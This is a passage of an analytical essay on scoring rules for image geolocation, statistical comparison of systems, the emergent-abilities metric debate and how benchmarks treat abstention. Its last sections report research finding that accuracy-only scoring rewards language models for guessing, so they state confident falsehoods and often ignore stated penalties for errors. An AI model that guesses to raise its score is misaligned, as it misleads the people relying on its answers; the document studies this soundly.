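If no place has half the probability, a compromise can be the best answer even under GeoScore. Take three equally likely places at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length s on a flat map. The centre is s/√3, or about 0.577s, from each corner. A pin on a corner is exactly right a third of the time and misses by s the rest of the time, so its mean distance is 0.667s. Mean distance therefore favours the centre whatever the size of the triangle. (On a globe, this fails only when the sides are longer than about 12,750 km.)

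For GeoScore, the centre beats a corner when

e^(−s/(√3·L)) > (1 + 2e^(−s/L)) / 3.

Solving numerically gives s < 0.755L, or about 1,127 km. The Earth's curvature lowers this limit by only about 3 km.

| Length of each side | Mean distance, centre | Mean distance, corner | GeoScore, centre | GeoScore, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 577 km | 667 km | 3,396 | 3,372 |
| 3,000 km | 1,732 km | 2,000 km | 1,567 | 2,113 |

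At 1,000 km, the choice hardly changes the GeoScore. At 3,000 km, placing the pin at the centre lowers the expected score by about a quarter, even though the mean distance is still lower there.

Threshold accuracy can favour a pin midway between two possible locations. If three equally likely locations form an equilateral triangle with 1,400 km sides, and a pin scores when it is within 750 km of the true location, a pin at the centre never scores because it is 808 km from every corner. A pin at a corner scores a third of the time. The midpoint of a side is the best choice because it is 700 km from two of the corners and so scores two thirds of the time.

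The best pin depends on the metric and is not always the most probable place. Suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 40 per cent to Mexico City and 30 per cent each to Copenhagen and Stockholm. Copenhagen and Stockholm are 522 km apart, so a pin on one scores about 3,520 points when the true location is the other. A pin on Copenhagen has an expected GeoScore of about 2,560, compared with about 2,005 for Mexico City. Its mean distance from the true location is also lower, at about 3,960 km compared with 5,730 km. With a 25 km threshold, however, Mexico City is the best answer.

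In practice, the possible places usually cover whole regions, as in "somewhere in Norway or somewhere in New Zealand". Under GeoScore, the estimator should choose one region and compromise within it. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (Dufour, Picard et al., 2024) describes a photograph of the inside of an American football stadium, for which the model spread its probability over the major American cities with National Football League teams. If the league's 30 stadiums were equally likely, a pin on any one of them would have about a one in 30 chance of being within 25 km of the truth. But Kansas City is within 2,500 km of all the others, so a pin there would be certain to pass the "continent" threshold, even if the estimator had recognised only the sport.

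### Why early systems chose cells on a map

Training a neural network to output coordinates raises the same problem. Suppose the network can't distinguish between a set of training photographs, 60 per cent of which come from A and 40 per cent from B. It must give the same answer for all of them, and training pushes that answer towards the optimal report for the loss. If the loss is squared distance, the network learns to put the pin 1,200 km from A, where none of the photographs came from.

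*PlaNet* explains that it doesn't predict coordinates directly because a network that does so has to commit to one point and has no natural way to express uncertainty, especially when several separate places are plausible. The paper's examples are a photograph of a fjord that could be in Norway or New Zealand, and one of the Rialto Bridge, which stands in Venice but has a replica in Las Vegas. Norway's Geirangerfjord and New Zealand's Milford Sound are about 17,700 km apart, so a pin halfway between them would earn about 13 points out of 5,000.

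PlaNet used 26,263 map cells, which were smaller where photographs were more common, and guessed the centre of the most probable cell. It left out cells with fewer than 50 photographs, so it could not guess a point in the middle of an ocean.

Changing the loss for the coordinates doesn't remove the problem. Astruc and colleagues tested a coordinate-predicting model whose loss was the absolute error in the coordinates, which rewards choosing the median latitude and the median longitude separately. If an estimator gives Mexico City a 40 per cent chance, Lima 30 and Madrid 30, the median latitude is Mexico City's and the median longitude is Lima's, so the pin lands in the sea between Jamaica and Cuba.

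Astruc and colleagues compared the approaches using the same image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers. Predicting coordinates gave an average GeoScore of 2,052 and a mean error of 2,992 km. Choosing among about 11,000 cells raised GeoScore by 35 per cent, to 2,772, but lowered the mean error by only 5 per cent, to 2,832 km. This difference would be expected if the coordinate model hedged between distant places, because GeoScore penalises hedging far more than mean distance does. But the two models also had different learning problems, so the results don't prove that hedging was the cause. Predicting a position within the chosen cell improved both results further, to 3,036 points and 2,518 km.

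Even a model that outputs a probability distribution can have this fault if the distribution has only one peak. Dufour and colleagues tested a model that describes its beliefs as a single round hump on the globe (a von Mises–Fisher distribution). It performed much like a model that predicts coordinates, because for a hump of any given width, the training loss is lowest when the centre lies in the direction of the average arrow. The model therefore learns the optimal pin for squared distance. A mixture of several humps could represent "Ireland or New Zealand". In their test, the mixture fit the true locations better than the single hump did, but its GeoScore was even lower, which they attribute to overfitting.

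A system that picks the most probable cell may miss the most probable region. Suppose Norway has 90 per cent of the probability, divided equally among 15 cells, and a single cell in New Zealand has the other 10 per cent. Each Norwegian cell has only 6 per cent, so the system picks New Zealand. The training loss doesn't correct this because, as Astruc and colleagues point out, it penalises a guess in a neighbouring cell as heavily as one on another continent.

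Vo, Jacobs and Hays (2017), in *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They compared six divisions of the world, with between 10 and 7,011 cells. The finest division gave the best results at the street and city thresholds, but the divisions into 80 and 359 cells did best at the continent threshold. Split probability is probably only part of the reason, since smaller cells also contain fewer training photographs.

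They also tried a method without cells. For each test photograph, their system retrieved the 100 most similar photographs with known locations, spread each location into a smooth bump on the map, added the bumps together and put the pin at the highest point. This is close to the exact solution for threshold accuracy, which would replace each bump with a flat disc whose radius is the threshold. The width of the bumps should therefore match the threshold. On Im2GPS3k, widening the bumps from 1 to 16 degrees, with the same retrieved photographs, raised accuracy at 2,500 km from 53.8 to 58.9 per cent and lowered it at 25 km from 20.9 to 13.8 per cent. Vo and colleagues note that a system that could submit a different pin for each threshold would do better than any of their single settings.

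The same reasoning applies to an estimator who hasn't seen the photograph and knows only where people tend to take pictures. Vo and colleagues used London, the region with the most photographs in their data, as the answer to every question, and called this practically the best possible strategy without looking at the image. That is right for a small threshold. At a threshold of 2,500 km, the best blind guess is the centre of the circle of that radius containing the most photographs, which could be some distance from London.

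### Combining sixteen guesses

Newer systems often generate locations at random in proportion to their probability, so asking twice about the same photograph can produce two different pins. A single random draw is a poor way to choose the pin. In the two-place example, naming A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time gives an expected GeoScore of 2,922, whereas always naming A gives 3,268.

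One remedy is to sharpen the distribution before drawing from it. Dufour and colleagues do this with a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what the model predicts with the image and without it. If sharpening raised the share of draws at A from 60 to 90 per cent, the expected GeoScore would be 3,181. The researchers found that stronger guidance raised GeoScore but made the distribution cover the range of true locations less well. They therefore use guidance when the model has to give a single location and switch it off when they want its probabilities.

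Another remedy is to draw several locations and combine them. *X Marks the Spot* tests this with 16 draws per photograph. The simplest rule averaged the positions of all 16. The other rules grouped the draws into clusters, joining any two within 200 km, and kept only the largest cluster. They then took either its mean position or its medoid, the draw closest to that mean.

The table shows results for the version of the model built on GeoCLIP, a system that represents locations as lists of numbers. The first two columns give results on the OpenStreetView-5M test images, and the other five on YFCC4k, a set of about 4,000 Flickr photographs. The researchers trained a separate model of the same design for each set.

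| Rule | Mean error | GeoScore | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 851 km | 4,095 | 30.1% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 82.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 767 km | 4,081 | 26.1% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| Mean of largest cluster | 790 km | 4,142 | 28.5% | 48.5% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Medoid of largest cluster | 790 km | 4,141 | 30.8% | 49.5% | 61.6% | 72.6% | 83.3% |

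Averaging reduced the mean error by about a tenth, more than any other rule, but made every other figure in the table worse. At the 25 km threshold, it lost six percentage points, while the medoid gained two. According to the paper, averaging pulls the answer into the space between separate clusters. The loss shrinks at wider thresholds, to under one point at 2,500 km, as expected if many of the averaged pins land between plausible places.

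The lower mean error is weak evidence that averaging uses the model's knowledge well. By the triangle inequality, the average of several pins on a flat map can't be farther from the truth than the pins are on average, whether the pins are good or bad. This can fail on a globe when the pins are thousands of kilometres apart, but it usually holds. Averaging can still lower GeoScore, which fell by 14 points here.

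Within the largest cluster, the mean did slightly better at 200 km and the medoid did better at 1 km and 25 km. This is likely because Flickr photographs are concentrated around landmarks. A drawn location can fall exactly on a landmark, while the mean of several draws may fall between two. The paper recommends the medoid as the safest choice because it is always a location that the model produced.

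These differences are modest compared with those in the two-place example. For many photographs the 16 draws presumably agree, so every rule gives nearly the same pin. The researchers also used guidance, which sharpens the model's distribution and so would make the draws agree more often. The gains on a third test set, Im2GPS3k, were smaller and less consistent. Drawing 16 locations also takes 16 times as much computation as drawing one.

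Choosing the largest cluster has become a common approach. *DualGeo* (2026) applies it to the locations of retrieved photographs, on the grounds that correct matches tend to lie close together and false ones tend to be isolated. It then re-ranks the candidates using the centre of the largest cluster as a reference point. If there are no clusters, it uses the mean of all the coordinates, which is a doubtful fallback because a mean is least likely to be near any candidate when the candidates are scattered.

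The largest cluster isn't the best answer under every scoring rule. In the example of Mexico City, Copenhagen and Stockholm, grouping places within 200 km would leave three separate clusters and select Mexico City, although a pin on Copenhagen has a higher expected GeoScore. For mean distance, the best pin in theory is the geometric median of the draws, which *X Marks the Spot* did not test. An estimator with 16 draws can also look for the best pin directly, by scoring each draw against all 16 as if each were the truth and keeping the one with the highest average.

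A further experiment in *X Marks the Spot* comes close to doing this for a threshold of 50 km. GeoRanker rates each candidate location, and the researchers increased each rating by the share of the 16 draws that lay within 50 km of the candidate. If the draws represent the right beliefs, that share is the candidate's expected accuracy at 50 km. On YFCC4k, GeoRanker's accuracy at 25 km rose from 43.3 to 45.4 per cent, and its median error fell from 121 km to 80 km.

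## Can the choice of metric change which system looks better?

Yes, even when both systems take the same test. The table compares two pairs of models on the OpenStreetView-5M test images. In each pair, one model predicts coordinates directly and the other is a classifier, which chooses from a list of map cells or cities. *X Marks the Spot* lists the figures for the first pair side by side. The classifier in that pair is ISNs, a 2018 model by Müller-Budack and colleagues. Astruc and colleagues built both models in the second pair on the same image encoder.

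| | Mean error | GeoScore | Right country | Right region | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates (StreetCLIP encoder) | 1,481 km | 3,028 | 56.5% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| ISNs classifier | 2,308 km | 3,331 | 66.8% | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Coordinates (CLIP encoder) | 2,992 km | 2,052 | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| City classifier (CLIP encoder) | 3,217 km | 2,600 | 52.2% | 28.5% | 4.9% |

In both pairs the coordinate model has the lower mean error, and the classifier does better on every other measure.

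Hedging would explain this pattern. When a photograph could plausibly show several places, training pushes a coordinate model towards a point between them, which limits its mean error but is rarely in the right city. A classifier instead predicts one of those places.

The averages suggest that ISNs, the classifier, is right more often than the coordinate model above it but much further off when it is wrong. A model that was exactly right on 66 per cent of photographs and missed the rest by about 6,850 km would match both the mean error and the GeoScore of ISNs. Matching the coordinate model on both would require being exactly right on 56 per cent and missing the rest by about 3,360 km. Real errors come in all sizes, so these figures only approximate how the two models differ.

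The models in the first comparison had different encoders. The coordinate model used StreetCLIP, which had already been trained for geolocation, unchanged, whereas Astruc and colleagues fine-tuned all of ISNs on their training images. When both models use the same encoder, the coordinate model's advantage in mean error shrinks from 36 per cent to 7 per cent. Much of the 827 km gap in the first pair may therefore come from the encoder, but the ranking still reverses when the encoders match.

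The metric also affects what researchers build. Astruc and colleagues tried an extra training objective that makes the network represent photographs from the same area similarly. Grouping photographs by region raised GeoScore from 2,893 to 3,028 but increased the mean error from 2,085 to 2,131 km. Grouping them by country gave the lowest mean error, 2,005 km, but a GeoScore of only 2,903. They used regions in their final model, whereas a team selecting by mean error would have used countries.

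### Three metrics, three winners

*X Marks the Spot* provides a cleaner example. The researchers trained versions of one model that differed only in how they represented locations. Three versions described a location with wave patterns on the globe, and a higher setting added shorter waves, which can represent finer detail.

| Detail setting | Mean error | Median error | GeoScore | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
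| 10 | 825 km | 116.9 km | 4,042 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 856 km | 101.9 km | 4,051 | 10.7% |
| 40 | 979 km | 83.4 km | 4,023 | 13.9% |

The coarsest version has the best mean error, the finest has the best median error, and the middle one has the best GeoScore. The middle version's nine-point lead over the coarsest is small and could be due to chance. Finer detail seems to have improved the typical answer while making the worst answers worse or more frequent.

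The ranking of current leading systems also depends on the metric. One version of the model in *X Marks the Spot* uses SatCLIP, which learned to represent locations from satellite images. This version has a higher GeoScore than *HierLoc*, at 4,125 against 3,963, but its mean error is also higher, at 912 km against 861 km, and it names the right city slightly less often.

A system from 2026 can lose to one from 2016 at one distance threshold and beat it at another. On the Flickr photographs of YFCC4k, PlaNet, the 2016 system, placed 5.6 per cent within 1 km and 22.2 per cent within 200 km. Another satellite-based version of the 2026 model, using an encoder called TTE, placed 0.9 per cent within 1 km and 55.3 per cent within 200 km. *X Marks the Spot* suggests that satellite images help little with a photograph of a café menu or a museum hall, and that the encoder represents fine detail poorly.

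### A famous prompt on 200 photographs

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that OpenAI's o3 model was surprisingly good at working out where a photograph was taken. She used a long prompt. When o3 got a photograph wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to the prompt. Many people credited the prompt with the results.

Sean Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) compares that prompt with a short default prompt on 200 photographs from Wikimedia Commons, Geograph Britain and Ireland, and iNaturalist. It also tests two newer models with the default prompt.

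| | Median error | Mean error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, default prompt | 83.2 km | 440.7 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, famous prompt | 102.3 km | 481.9 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, default prompt | 163.3 km | 638.9 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, default prompt | 156.5 km | 645.9 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The famous prompt looks harmful by median error, which it raises by 23 per cent, but it makes almost no difference to the number of hits within 25 km (59 against 58). GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 on median error and on all three thresholds but has a higher mean error.

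Some readers worried that the models' training data included these public photographs. Goedecke replied that the models would then have done better, and that the comparison between prompts would still be useful. The second point is stronger, because a model can be trained on a photograph without memorizing its location.

### Which of these differences could be chance?

A different set of 200 photographs would have given different numbers. If a share p of n photographs are hits, the standard error of that share, its typical random variation from one sample to another, is

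√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 200 photographs and a share near one half, the standard error of the share is 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent shares has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5 points. As a rough rule, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference once it reaches about twice its standard error, which here is 10 points, or 20 photographs.

The default prompt's lead of ten photographs within 100 km is half that. The difference in medians is no clearer. For 200 photographs, a 95 per cent interval for the median runs from about the 86th smallest error to the 115th. Interpolating between the published figures gives roughly 60 to 115 km for the default prompt and 70 to 145 km for the famous one, so the intervals overlap heavily.

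Goedecke writes that the basic prompt "did better on average", which is true of the sample but only weak evidence that it would do better on new photographs. The totals are stronger evidence against a large benefit from the famous prompt. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the famous prompt's effect on hits within 100 km runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 5. Goedecke suggests that even 40 photographs would have cast doubt on the prompt, but with a sample that small, the interval would extend about 22 points either side of the result.

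The reversal between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be noise. Their mean errors differ by 7 km, or 1,400 km in total over 200 photographs, so moving one pin to another continent could reverse the order. At least 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's total error comes from the 52 photographs that it missed by more than 500 km. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 47 km for each mean in the table. GPT-5.5 placed 13 more photographs within 25 km than GPT-5.4 did. That lead is 1.8 standard errors, which is more suggestive but still not conclusive.

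o3's lead over both newer models is harder to attribute to chance. With the default prompt, it placed 32 more photographs within 100 km than GPT-5.5 and 35 more than GPT-5.4, and both differences are more than three standard errors. It also ranks above both models on every measure in the table.

### Comparing systems photograph by photograph

These calculations treat the two sets of results as independent, but both systems were tested on the same photographs. Both do worse on a bare field than on a famous landmark, for example. Comparing the results photograph by photograph removes much of this shared variation.

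Within 100 km, the default prompt was right on 109 photographs and the famous prompt on 99, but these totals alone don't show how easily chance could produce the difference. That also depends on how many photographs the prompts disagreed on. Suppose each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. If the prompts disagreed on only ten photographs and the default prompt got all ten right, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 500 tests. If they disagreed on 40, with the default prompt right on 25 and the famous prompt on 15, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 15 per cent of tests.

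For scores such as GeoScore, the standard error of the average difference is

σ · √( 2(1 − ρ) / n ),

where σ is the standard deviation of each system's scores and ρ is the correlation between them. If σ is 1,500 points and there are 200 photographs, the standard error is 150 points when the scores are unrelated and 67 when the correlation is 0.8. A lead of 150 points would be unremarkable in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second.

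Paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap, makes this comparison without a separate formula for each metric:

1. List both systems' errors for every photograph.
2. Draw 200 photographs at random from the 200, allowing repeats and keeping each photograph's two errors together.
3. Compute the metric for both systems on this new set and record the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

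If that range excludes zero, the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the difference. The procedure works for medians, means, thresholds and GeoScore, though it is less reliable when a few very large errors dominate the mean. Photographs from the same drive along a road are not independent, so whole drives should be resampled instead of individual photographs.

Running the same prompt twice is a useful control when testing chatbots. Their answers vary from run to run, so the gap between the two runs gives an idea of how large a difference can arise by chance.

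The reversals on OpenStreetView-5M pass an even stricter check. No error can exceed about 20,015 km, and a set of distances with mean m and maximum M has a standard deviation of at most √(m(M − m)). If the 210,122 images are independent, the standard error of the 225 km gap between the city classifier and the rival model that predicts coordinates is therefore at most 32 km, whatever the distribution of errors, so the choice of images can't plausibly explain the reversal. However, copies of a network trained from different random starting points also score differently, and measuring that variation requires training several copies, not resampling the images.

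Results on older test sets are much less certain. *HierLoc* reports a median error of 21.4 km on Im2GPS, against 70.5 km for PIGEON, but only 10.5 per cent of its pins fall within 1 km, against 14.8 per cent for PIGEON. Im2GPS has 237 photographs, so the 1 km difference is about ten photographs, or 1.4 standard errors if the results are independent. At 25 km, *HierLoc* leads by about 26 photographs, or 2.4 standard errors. The evidence for its lead at city scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for its deficit at street scale.

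### How steady progress can look sudden

Different metrics can also show different rates of progress. Suppose a system's median error starts at 16 km and halves with each new generation, and its errors always follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. The share of errors within a radius r is then Φ(ln(r / median)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

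| Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Average GeoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km | 0.3% | 67% | 4,914 |
| 8 km | 2% | 87% | 4,956 |
| 4 km | 8% | 97% | 4,978 |
| 2 km | 24% | 99% | 4,989 |
| 1 km | 50% | 99.9% | 4,994 |
| 0.5 km | 76% | 100% | 4,997 |

The underlying change is the same at every step, but measured progress depends on the metric. With a 1 km threshold, the system looks useless for two generations and then improves rapidly, while with a 25 km threshold nearly all the progress comes at the start. GeoScore barely changes because its scale of 1,492.7 km is far too coarse for errors this small.

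Small test sets exaggerate the jump. If a system's true share of guesses within 1 km is 0.3 per cent, a test with 200 photographs has a 57 per cent chance of recording no hits, which makes the system look as if it has no ability at all.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A dispute about language models centred on the same problem. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried some safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

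Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps in measured ability came from the metric. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that probability rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, while the expected number of wrong digits falls more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

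"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares metrics on the GPT-3 family of models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly as models grew. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. There were also many chances to find a jump by luck, because BIG-Bench's 220 or more tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families allow roughly 88,000 combinations.

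Their last experiment is closest to geolocation. They took image-reconstruction networks whose squared error fell smoothly with size and scored them instead by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, an ability seemed to appear abruptly. Threshold accuracy applies the same kind of cutoff to distances on a map. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported jumps were products of the analysis, not that real jumps are impossible.

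Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the strict metric measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Partial credit is less arbitrary in geolocation, because a pin 2 km away is usually more useful than one 2,000 km away. But a search team that can cover only a 1 km radius gains a great deal when the share of pins within 1 km of the target rises from 8 to 50 per cent, even if the model's knowledge improved steadily.

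Wei added that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple choice. It can in the lognormal example, where every figure in the 1 km column can be calculated from the median errors and their spread. The prediction would fail if the shape of the error distribution changed, for instance because a new model began to recognize individual streets.

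Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance still jumped under metrics with partial credit, and later work found similar evidence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU, a four-option exam, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. This is good evidence that partial credit doesn't remove every threshold. But the rise after the threshold was gradual, so the results support a much weaker claim than that performance leaps suddenly.

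A smooth metric may not make progress predictable either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in calculating multiple-choice scores. They started with the log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. For about 90 per cent of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this value had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. The score now also depended on the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers, which fluctuated as models grew. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth measure of squared error in the probabilities, did not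 restore the relationship, and converting to accuracy weakened it further.

The dispute continues. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

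*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claimed jump by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and varying the prompts. For a geolocation test, the easiest first step is to plot the full distribution of errors for each generation of models. If the whole distribution shifts by a similar factor each time, a jump in accuracy at 1 km comes from the threshold. If a separate group of very small errors appears, the model has probably learned to do something new.

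## When does a scoring rule reward guessing, abstaining or taking risks against rivals?

So far the estimator has had to answer, and only its own score has mattered. Many tests let it decline to answer, and in a contest an answer matters only relative to other people's answers. Either change can alter the optimal report, sometimes drastically.

### How sure should an estimator be before it answers?

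Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the estimator's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·L,

which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above some confidence t sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a confidence threshold of 50 per cent for answering requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75 per cent requires a penalty of 3 points, and 90 per cent requires 9. Under the 75 per cent rule, someone who is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should decline. Awarding t points for declining, where t is the threshold as a fraction, and nothing for a wrong answer has the same effect, since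 subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rule.

Examiners have long used such penalties. Examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) include India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point puts the threshold at 20 per cent, the chance that a blind guess is right, so guessing blindly gains nothing on average. Anyone who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

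GeoScore has no such threshold. Even a pin on the far side of the Earth earns a fraction of a point (under a hundredth), so any pin scores higher than declining if declining earns zero. Mao and colleagues scored declining as zero in their test, and GPT-5.2 declined 57 of the 80 locations. Random pins on those 57 would have raised its average by about 86 points if each had earned 120 points, the average Astruc and colleagues reported for random pins.

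If declining earned 2,000 points instead, the estimator should answer only when its best pin has an expected GeoScore above 2,000. An estimator with a single candidate place, and no idea where else the photograph could be from, should answer if it is more than about 40 per cent sure of that place. In the earlier example of two places 3,000 km apart, the best pin has an expected score of 3,268, so the estimator should still answer. With three equally likely places at the corners of an equilateral triangle, it should answer only if the sides are shorter than about 3,440 km.

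Near misses earn partial credit, so whether to answer depends on more than the chance of being right. Someone who is certain to be within 1,300 km of the truth earns at least 2,093 points and should answer, even with almost no chance of landing within 25 km. Someone who has a 35 per cent chance of having recognised the exact street, but otherwise has no idea of the location, expects only about 1,750 points and should decline.

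Awarding points for abstaining also raises the baseline. A system that always abstains would average 2,000 points, about twice what the human annotators in Astruc and colleagues' study averaged when they had to guess. An examiner who adopts such a rule should therefore report how far each system scores above that baseline.

### Why accuracy alone favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this arithmetic to help explain why language models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They argue that early training makes some falsehoods likely and that the usual scoring helps them persist. When the score is the share of right answers, declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use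 these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up selecting for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that an unhelpful admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison shows how little accuracy can reveal. The last two columns give each model's calculated score per 100 questions if 1 or 3 points were deducted for each wrong answer.

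| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. Its lead disappears once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point per error, a model that never answered would outscore both.

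The lead in accuracy that o4-mini had over GPT-5-mini came from more guessing rather than more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reran both models with and without an instruction to make a best guess. Without it, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right, against 20.6 per cent for o4-mini. With it, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 per cent and got 21.8 per cent right, against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

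GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was correct on about 43 per cent of the questions it first chose to answer. If those answers stayed the same when it was told to guess, it was correct on only about 9 per cent of the questions it added.

### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of each question. For example, a question might specify that each mistake loses 3 points and that the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident. (Their 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) They call this an open rubric and want developers to add it to the benchmarks that people already follow, since specialised hallucination tests get little attention.

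If a question doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so a cautious model wins under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt and do best under both.

They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA without a stated rule, the safeguard cut errors for all four models tested but also cut accuracy, from 49 to 42 per cent for GPT-5, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty and an instruction to guess, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, and accuracy rose from 50 to 51 per cent. Because the model never declined in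 that test, the result doesn't show that declining no longer lowers accuracy.

All four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. They answered too often even though they had been told the penalty.

### Objections

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could respond perfectly to stated penalties and still guess when unsure if no penalty is stated. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a different objection, that declining more questions would damage the user experience. That objection applies to a high threshold, and an open rubric can set the threshold at zero.

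The preprint acknowledges that the scheme allows only right, wrong and "I don't know", which is the more serious difficulty for estimation tasks. Someone would first have to decide whether an answer of 45 piano tuners is wrong when the truth is 50. A distance score with a fixed score for abstaining avoids that problem because near misses still get partial credit.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a threshold ignores how a model spreads the rest of its belief. Take two models that each give the right option 40 per cent. One puts 59 per cent on wrong options and 1 per cent on "I don't know", while the other puts 21 per cent on wrong options and 39 per cent on "I don't know". Burns thinks the second deserves a better score, and proposes

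(probability on the right answer − probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know"),

which gives −0.19 to the first model and +0.12 to the second.

The formula does separate them, but a model can score higher by misreporting its beliefs. With two options and a belief of 60 per cent in one of them, an honest report has an expected score of 0.04, while claiming certainty in that option has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model's strongest belief is below 50 per cent, its best report puts everything on "I don't know". A model that maximises its score therefore answers at the same threshold as it would under a 1-point penalty. The rule can describe models that don't exploit it, but it gives no better incentive than that penalty.

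### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The proposal works only if models adjust to the threshold they are given. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, the four models declined more questions as the threshold rose, with one exception. Two other groups found that models barely adjusted.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident. The models typically declined less than 1 per cent of the questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong.

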